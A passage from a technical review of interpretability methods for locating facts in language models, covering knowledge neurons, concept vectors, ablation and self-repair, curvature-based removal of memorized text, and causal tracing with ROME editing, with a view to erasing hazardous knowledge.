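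Researchers have used this method for much more than locating facts. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists studies that used it to find neurons for bias, particular languages and cultures. The scoring has also diverged from the original method, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that the versions now used for internal neurons are not guaranteed to have the mathematical properties that justified the original.

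### Grammar neurons and routing neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same selection method to grammar. In BERT, the method selected one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Both were in the upper layers, where the method also finds neurons for facts. When they silenced the plural neuron, plural words became less likely and most singular words became more likely. The effect extended to words they had not used to find the neuron.

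Editing the neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed the answers. In the grammar tests, it overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and the dataset. An average drop of 29% in probability can leave the answer unchanged. A model that gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.90 would still give it 0.64 after such a drop, well ahead of any other city.

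They conclude that these neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Finding grammar neurons does not establish this, since a model has to store its grammar somewhere too. Their better evidence is that silencing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less likely. English grammar allows "scattered rioting", but the word appears more often with plurals, so the neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together. The same may be true of neurons for facts. The sentences that most strongly activated the neurons for Ireland's capital called Dublin "the capital", while those that activated them least named both Dublin and Ireland without the word "capital". The neurons could therefore hold knowledge of the capital, or they could be responding to the word "capital" near "Ireland".

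*Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a replication on a model that, unlike BERT, uses only the preceding text. Eight neurons each appeared among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 prompts, although the prompts had answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that the neurons route information without containing the answer. By the formula above, zeroing any one neuron with a positive score should lower the probability, so either the neurons interact strongly or the replication scored them differently. The replication leaves open whether BERT's neurons are of the same kind, and the small overlap between the neurons found for different facts in BERT suggests that many are not.

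Such routing neurons score highly for every prompt, so requiring a neuron to score highly across different wordings of a fact does not exclude them. Excluding them requires comparing a neuron's scores across different facts.

### Different wordings select different neurons

The selection method assumes that prompts for one fact share the neurons that hold it, and it discards neurons that appear for only a few wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption by selecting neurons for each wording separately and computing a consistency score:

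$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons selected for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons selected for any wording}} .$$

If three wordings select the neurons {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}, only A, one of the eight neurons, appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125.

Three attribution methods classed the same 77% of facts in Meta's open model Llama 3 8B as inconsistent, meaning that their scores fell below a fixed threshold. The figure for the much older GPT-2 was 42%. Another way of setting the threshold gave 70% for Llama 3 and 53% for GPT-2. But the scores were low throughout. Even the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 averaged only 0.16 with the method of Dai and colleagues.

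Unreliable attribution might explain some of this, so Chen and colleagues also tried erasing facts. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, they zeroed the weights of the neurons selected for one wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others, so the neurons mattered mostly for the wording used to select them. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but it also lowered the score for preserving unrelated answers from 0.90 to 0.50 and doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

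Chen and colleagues infer that such neurons are associated with the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. Neurons found with one phrasing of a question about a pathogen could therefore be the wrong ones for another phrasing. Anyone who deletes them should test the deletion on phrasings that were not used to find them.

### Words decoded from weights

Probes and attribution scores both depend on activations. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, instead examine the weights directly. Multiplying a neuron's output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ by $E$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final stream into token scores, gives

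$$s = E\,w_{\text{out}},$$

and the highest scores in $s$ belong to the tokens that the neuron directly promotes when it is active. For one neuron in Llama 2 7B, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". Hong and colleagues call such a list of weights a concept vector.

*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), a preprint by Hong and colleagues, describes the search in Llama 2 and OLMo 7B, another open model. Each model has 352,256 candidate vectors. Hong and colleagues used a simple score to discard 30% of them, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of the rest expressed one concept, and reviewed the highest-rated vectors by hand. This left 375 vectors across the two models.

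To validate the vectors, the researchers added random noise to one at a time and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the answers about its own concept changed substantially and the other answers stayed similar. About a quarter failed, which left 285, so the readable words decoded from a vector were a good but imperfect guide to what it does.

They then applied standard unlearning methods to the concepts. The table gives results for Llama 2. Overlap in top words is the share of tokens in the vector's before and after lists that appear in both. Similarity of answers measures how closely the wording of the model's answers matches their wording before unlearning, where 1 means no change.

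| Method | Overlap in top words | Similarity of answers about the concept | Similarity of answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training the model to predict articles on the concept badly) | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Preference training (rewarding text about something else) | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT (editing MLP weights in four layers) | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Damaging the concept vector itself | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

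Gradient ascent and preference training drastically changed the model's answers but barely changed the concept vectors. In a separate test on ten concepts, preference training lowered the vectors' average activation from 2.50 to 1.42, and two prompts designed to defeat unlearning raised it back to between 2.0 and 2.2. This suggests the model still had the vectors but used them less.

Even when a vector is intact, unlearning may have altered other weights that hold part of the knowledge, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Damaging the vector changed the answers less than the other methods did, and they believe that other weights probably encode the concept too. The vectors were also less active when the questions were in a less widely used language, perhaps because the model uses different vectors for that language.

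Answers about other concepts changed almost as much, so the damage was also less specific than the validation suggests. An extra round of training on the damaged vector may explain this, because damaging a vector for some other concept left the answers almost unchanged.

The 285 concepts are also favourable cases, because the search kept only concepts with a clear and causally important vector, about one candidate in 2,500. It covered only MLP weights, and a model may spread many concepts across vectors that look like nonsense when decoded. Like the bioweapons features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a readable vector identifies a subject more than a fact. The tokens "Wand" and "Herm" link a vector to Harry Potter, but not to a particular fact such as who wrote the books.

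### From candidates to tests

All three methods are mainly useful for making causal experiments practical by narrowing down what to test. Testing 350,000 vectors one by one on dozens of questions would be slow, but testing a shortlist of 50 is easy. Benchmarks such as *LACUNA* (2026), which plants invented personal data in chosen weights, let researchers check whether a method's shortlist contains those weights.

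By the standards of engram research, a shortlist from probes or decoded vectors would meet only the observational criterion, which components with no causal role can also meet. Attribution comes closer to causal evidence because it estimates the effect of switching a neuron off, but a neuron that routes information can score as highly as one that stores the answer. Hong and colleagues ran a causal test by adding noise to their vectors, and about a quarter of the candidates that had looked convincing when decoded failed it.

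## Evidence from switching parts of a model off

Hong and colleagues damaged their candidate vectors to see what the model lost. Researchers can use ablation to run the same test of necessity on any component, from a single neuron to a whole MLP block.

A network component has no off state, because later layers process the residual stream whatever it contains. The experimenter therefore has to choose a value to replace the component's output, and a bad choice can break the model for reasons unrelated to the hazardous knowledge.

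### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, assuming that later layers treat zero as absence. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every prompt, and a later neuron works only if it receives at least 4. The first neuron carries no information about any capital, but setting it to zero disables the later one and every answer that depends on it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the risk that zeroing an irrelevant component will push later, relevant ones outside their normal range.

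Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. In the example the average is 5, so the replacement doesn't disrupt the model. But the average is neutral only if the reference prompts are varied enough. Suppose another neuron outputs 4 on questions about Australia's capital and 0 on everything else. Its average over 40 wordings of the Australian question is 4, so ablating it with that average changes nothing and the neuron looks irrelevant. Its average over questions about 100 countries is 0.04, so using that average instead removes the signal.

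Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. The model actually produces such values, but they carry information about the other prompt. For example, a value taken from a question about France may add "Paris" to an answer about Australia.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of harm spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the original information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage on average:

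$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Any value chosen independently of the prompt removes the same information, so damage beyond the minimum must come from the choice of value.

Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, was tested on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from something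 other than lost information. Optimal ablation is still a poor choice for testing a single fact, because if every test prompt has the answer "Canberra", the least damaging constant may be one that makes the model more likely to answer "Canberra".

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one in the same words apart from one detail. If a neuron outputs $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then a replacement value $v$ amounts to a dose of

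$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the partner statement. If a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false one, which doubles it. Neither is the dose of 0 that would remove the difference.

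### A small network with two copies and one relay

Even with a perfect replacement value, ablation can mislead in two ways, and a network small enough to work by hand shows both. Parts U and V each store the fact about Australia, and each adds 1 to a "Canberra" signal when someone asks for its capital. Part W stores the fact about France and adds 1 to a "Paris" signal. All signals pass through a relay, R, which caps each at 1 and sends it to the output:

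$$\text{score(Canberra)} = r\,\min(1, u+v), \qquad \text{score(Paris)} = r\,\min(1, w).$$

Each letter is 1 while its part works and 0 after ablation. The network gives an answer if its score is above 0.5.

| Parts ablated | Score for Canberra | Score for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| U | 1 | 1 |
| V | 1 | 1 |
| U and V | 0 | 1 |
| W | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

U and V both store the fact, so ablating only one of them leaves the answer unchanged and gives a false negative. Ablating R removes the answer, but this is a false positive because R doesn't store the fact. R passes on whatever it receives, and its weights would be the same if Australia's capital were Sydney.

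Joint ablation exposes the two copies. If $d$ is the drop in the score for Canberra, the interaction between U and V is

$$d(U,V) - d(U) - d(V) = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1,$$

whereas the interaction between U and the unrelated W is 0. The difficulty is knowing which parts to remove together. The 32-layer example model described earlier has 1,024 attention heads, which makes 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Recording scores as well as answers sometimes helps. Without the cap in R, losing one copy would lower the score from 2 to 1 and give the redundancy away, even though the answer stayed the same.

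Researchers can also start from a run in which the model fails to give the answer and restore one part at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that this finds both of two redundant parts, since restoring either one is enough to bring the answer back. But restoring a shared part downstream of them also brings the answer back, so the test still can't distinguish a part that stores the knowledge from one that only passes it on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) concludes that methods that only switch parts off cannot fully recover redundant structure.

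Testing other facts reveals that R is a relay, because ablating it also makes the network lose Paris. Ablating U and V together makes the network lose Canberra but not Paris, while ablating W makes it lose Paris but not Canberra. Neurologists call this a double dissociation. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) gives the classic case from brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but still understand language, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

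Both halves of the pattern are needed because some facts are more fragile than others. If the signal for Canberra were weaker than the one for Paris, mild damage almost anywhere could make the model lose Canberra first. That difference could not also explain why damage elsewhere makes the model lose Paris but keep Canberra.

### Backup components in language models

Real models contain something close to the two copies. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for them among the knowledge neurons of two multilingual models. They first selected neurons that barely changed the probability of the right answer when suppressed alone, then looked for pairs that lowered it sharply when suppressed together. They call the members of such pairs degenerate knowledge neurons. Each member may also serve facts that the other does not, so neither is simply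 a backup. They searched only for pairs to keep the number of tests manageable. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea to larger groups that can each express the same fact.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Three attention heads, the primary name movers, normally contribute much to the right answer. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the primaries and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the researchers ablated the primaries but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had been helping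 to preserve it.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in every measurement made on them individually in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the primaries present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A random backup head outranked a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, did not reveal the backups. The method keeps the compute needed for joint ablation manageable, but only for someone who already knows the primary set. It was much weaker on a broader group of tasks. Its ranking agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

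The name task requires a model to copy a word from the prompt, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in factual recall in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a seven-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's score, with its total effect, which is how far the score falls after ablation once later layers have reacted.

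Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was switched off, with later layers restoring about 70% of the loss. A layer that directly adds 2 points to the right answer's score would then appear to contribute only 0.6. Part of the compensation came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

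The developers had trained this model without dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain the compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. It was incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes overshot, leaving more support for the answer than before the ablation. They attribute part of it to the rescaling step before the output, which can amplify what remains in the stream after a component is removed.

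Ahmad and colleagues dispute that any backup switches on. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's ability to separate true statements from false ones. They varied the strength of these neurons' signal and measured how 81 later units responded. If a unit were a backup that activated only after a loss, its response would stay flat and then rise. Instead, 68 of the units changed roughly in a straight line with the signal's strength, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at others fairly well. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights, which already opposed the main neurons' signal in the intact model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

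Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the primary heads increased the backups' contribution, which fits either account. The evidence for counterweights comes from true-or-false verdicts and one name task, so it may not extend to recalling a fact in free text. On both accounts, the drop from ablating a single part understates that part's importance. But while a backup is another route to the answer that survives the removal of the first, a counterweight need not hold any of the knowledge, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model holds a second copy.

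### Components that many tasks need

The usual defence against false positives is a random control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build one into their definition of necessity. For a set of components $S$ and a random set $S'$ of the same size and mix of types,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } S' - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

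They used attribution scores to choose heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. On most tasks the chosen set passed, since removing it hurt more than removing the random set. But removing the set chosen for a different task hurt almost as much. With one attribution method, removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points.

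The sets overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of Meta's open models, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Like the relay R, these 17 are needed for every task. A random control doesn't reveal this, because most random sets contain fewer such components. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) adds a useful precaution by spreading the ablated weights proportionally over all layers, so that damage to one critical layer cannot explain the result.

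Single neurons were far more specific. Switching off a task's own neurons had a larger effect than switching off another task's, by 29.4 points with one method and 26.8 with the other. But the neurons varied between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example also appeared in at least half of the others. This matches the earlier finding that different wordings of a fact select different neurons. A claim about a few neurons may therefore be specific but hold only for the prompts it was based on, while a claim about whole blocks may hold for every prompt because the model needs those blocks for every task.

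Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani compared the set of components for addition with the set for another task and removed only those unique to addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The loss was much larger on addition, but still substantial on the other tasks.

Full double dissociations are rare in language models. Niu and colleagues came close for grammar in GPT-2. Suppressing the neurons for singular verbs made singular verbs less likely and left plural ones almost untouched, and suppressing the plural neurons had an even clearer effect. The effects were weaker in the larger Llama 2. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) tried to reproduce the two aphasias by damaging between 0.5% and 2% of a model's units. Targeted damage lowered scores on a clinical language test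 more than random damage of the same size. In a standard model, however, damage aimed at one aphasia was hard to tell from damage aimed at the other. In a mixture-of-experts model, damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score faster, but a faster fall in one overall score is not a double dissociation.

For hazardous knowledge, the choice of comparison matters as much as the number of comparisons. If ablating part of a model makes it fail questions about nerve agents but not about French history, that could mean the part handles chemistry in general. It would be better to compare against equally difficult questions about pesticides, and to find another part whose removal makes the model fail the pesticide questions but not the nerve agent questions.

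### Removing memorized text from the weights

The experiments above mostly replace activations. Others delete part of the weights, which bears more directly on where knowledge is stored. In an early study of image classifiers, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that memorized examples depended on a few neurons scattered across many layers. They also trained networks to put memorized examples into neurons chosen in advance, so that a user could then discard those neurons. Later methods do the same for hazardous knowledge.

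Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorized text in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Curvature measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when someone shifts the weights in a given direction. For a memorized passage, the error rises sharply in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over millions of words. Directions that many texts share keep a high average curvature. Deleting the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove recitation and spare general skills.

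To find these directions, they split each weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j .$$

Each $v_j$ is a common pattern in the matrix's inputs, with strength $\mu_j$. Each $u_i$ is a common pattern in how changes to the matrix's output would affect the error, with strength $\lambda_i$. In the MLP blocks of layers 23 to 25, they kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total and deleted the rest.

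When given the opening words of a set of memorized passages, the model could recite 99.9% of them before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For famous quotations not used to design the edit, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With a rival method, which was trained on examples of memorized text, the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.04 to 22.84, and the damage to its other abilities varied widely.

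| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest kinds of fact. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized its arithmetic, or that exact calculation may need narrow, specialized directions. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same loss.

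The edit separates recitation from logic much better than it separates recitation from arithmetic or rare facts. Removing hazardous knowledge this way would likely run into the same problem. Details of a dangerous protocol are probably rare in training data, but so are many harmless technical facts, and curvature does not distinguish them by subject.

A comparison within the study also weakens any claim that the memorized text is in layers 23 to 25. Merullo and colleagues edited layer 21 using a standard way of splitting matrices that ignores curvature. Recitation fell to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with slightly less harm to ordinary prediction. Two different edits in different layers had almost the same effect. Both sites may hold part of the text, or both may lie on the path it takes to the output, as U, V and R all do in the small network.

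Their experiment on an image model gives a cleaner result. They trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, so that it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. The edit cut the share of these images that got the memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share that got the correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Deleting the random labels did no harm because they are useless for any other purpose, but real knowledge is rarely so isolated.

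### From a selective loss to a claim about storage

Even a clean double dissociation doesn't rule out a relay that serves only one fact. Suppose the small network had a separate relay for Canberra. Ablating it would make the network lose Canberra but keep Paris, and ablating W would do the reverse, even though the relay stores nothing. To distinguish the relay from U and V, a researcher has to test what each part contributes. Copying U into a network that has working relays but never learned the fact would make that network answer "Canberra", whereas copying the relay would not.

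Selective loss therefore supports a claim about necessity and specificity. If ablating 200 neurons removes a model's answers about nerve agents, leaves its answers about pesticides intact, and has a larger effect than ablating 200 comparable neurons, then the nerve agent answers depend on those neurons when someone asks in the ways tested. This could justify using the neurons as a switch for ordinary requests, but not telling a regulator that the knowledge is gone. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memorized passages, and they expect that further training would probably bring some of them back.

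## Causal tracing and whether it predicts where editing works

Unlike ablation, which removes activations, causal tracing restores them one at a time in a run where the model no longer produces the correct answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing and ROME, an editing method that changes a fact where the trace peaks. Many later editing methods follow the same two steps, an approach known as locate-then-edit, which assumes that the trace is a good guide to where to edit.

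### One prompt, three runs

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", to which the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researcher saves every activation. In a trace of this prompt that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
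3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one token $t$ and one layer $\ell$ with its clean value. The later layers then compute from this mixture.

The tracing effect is the gain in probability from the second run to the third:

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ \text{clean } h_{t,\ell}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

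If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, half of the 0.922 that the noise removed. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of the effects across the prompt. Like the 2012 mouse experiment with light, the test examines activity rather than the lasting change that underlies it.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Strong effects appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and, unexpectedly, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the "le" in "Needle". Restoring the residual stream at that token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLP blocks had added recovered up to 6.6 points,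 compared with 1.6 for the attention blocks.

They also held the MLP blocks at their noisy outputs while restoring the stream. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, which shows that the middle MLP blocks compute something the answer depends on. One block's contribution is usually too small to bring the answer back, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. This makes the map too coarse to single out one block. Hase and colleagues mostly restored five layers at a time in a 28-layer model.

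### From the trace to a rank-one edit

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP block as a lookup table. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and $Wk$ is what the block adds to the stream in response. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Compute the key for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
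2. Search for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new output:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $W'k = v_*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it in the formula keeps changes to the block's other outputs as small as possible.

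Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

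Causal tracing shows that the outputs of certain MLP blocks can restore the correct answer. Meng and colleagues inferred that the weights of those blocks store the fact and that changing those weights would replace it, and they based ROME on this inference. To check it, they tried edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits generalized best to new wordings at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. They took the match with the tracing map as confirmation that facts are stored there.

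The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Both maps average over many facts, so they can't show whether a fact whose trace peaks in an unusual layer is easier to edit there. Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit should work in any of these blocks, and its success can't show which one held the original fact.

### Testing the link fact by fact

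Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing for individual facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model already completed correctly. Editing with ROME and its successor MEMIT had worked well in layers 4 to 9, but the tracing effects for many of the facts peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

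They used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28), starting from the original model each time. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible gain in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}.$$

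Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 tended to be slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13), whereas they should be easier to edit if tracing finds the best place. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used all the edits to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect or both.

| Information used for the prediction | Variance in rewrite score explained |
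|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, a fact's own trace added only 0.1 percentage points.

The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when facts were located by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It also held for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where adding the trace raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. This last check matters because if each fact were spread over the whole network, any edit would affect part of it, and no trace could predict which edits succeed.

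### How much variation there was to explain

ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, even a perfect map of where knowledge is stored would have few differences to predict, so the correlation of −0.13 is weak evidence that causal tracing is misleading about where to edit.

The 94.7% also needs a caveat, because most of what the layer "explains" is that editing the last layer, layer 28, doesn't work. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 across all the rewrite scores. If eight of the nine layers average about 0.98, layer 28 must average close to zero to produce that spread. The likely reason is that ROME changes an MLP output at the last token of the subject, and after the final MLP block no attention block remains to carry the change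 to the end of the prompt.

Near-perfect scores do not explain the whole result, though. The layer left 5.3% of the variance unexplained, and the trace accounted for only about a fiftieth of that. For the score on reworded prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%. Even that small gain does not necessarily favour editing where the trace peaks. Facts with stronger traces did somewhat worse at most layers on an overall score that also counted rewording and effects on similar subjects.

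### Four altered editing problems

Hase and colleagues asked whether they had chosen the wrong kind of edit, since tracing restores a true answer from a noisy input, while ROME writes a false answer for a clean one. So they devised four other problems and tested each with ROME, MEMIT, one-layer fine-tuning and five-layer fine-tuning. They illustrate the problems with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column shows the largest gain, across the four editing methods, from adding the trace to a prediction based on the layer alone.

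| Problem | Input | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Clean | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Produce the answer the model gave under noise | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" likely | 3.2 points |

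Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as tracing. When five layers were fine-tuned, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained another 3.2 points. When one layer was fine-tuned, the figures were 69.7% and 2.7 points, so the choice of layer was a far better predictor than tracing in both cases. Hase and colleagues attribute Fact Forcing's stronger link with tracing to its noisy input, since Fact Amplification has the same goal but a clean input and showed a weaker link.

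Tracing and fine-tuning still differ in one way in Fact Forcing. Tracing restores the output that a layer normally produces for the clean prompt. Fine-tuning can train a layer to raise the probability of "Spain" even if that layer plays no part in recalling the university's location, much like the idle neurons retrained to answer "Sydney".

For hazardous knowledge, Fact Erasure is the most relevant row, because unlearning also tries to make a true answer unlikely. For all the editing methods tested, causal tracing added almost nothing to predictions of where this kind of edit works, even though a developer might expect a map of where a fact is stored to be most useful for erasing it.

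### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where activations carry information about the fact during a run, which is a different question from where a change to the weights best alters the answer. They still see value in tracing because it drew attention to the MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others.

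A component can also carry information without storing it, as the relay in the small network does. Tracing only the MLP contributions narrows the search, but an MLP block could still be transforming information that an earlier layer retrieved.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. An edit above the storage site can outweigh what the stored fact contributed, and an edit below it can change what the later layers receive. Either way, the weights that originally stored the fact may remain intact. In a suggestion similar to a conjecture by Meng and colleagues, they propose that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. They admit that this would be surprising, since arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that changing the order of layers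 makes little difference.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific mechanism. An MLP block usually has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many patterns of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 small, this is true of at least three quarters of the independent patterns. A pattern with no effect may still differ between two landmarks. Another pattern may be dormant, meaning that it can change the answer but normally stays constant.

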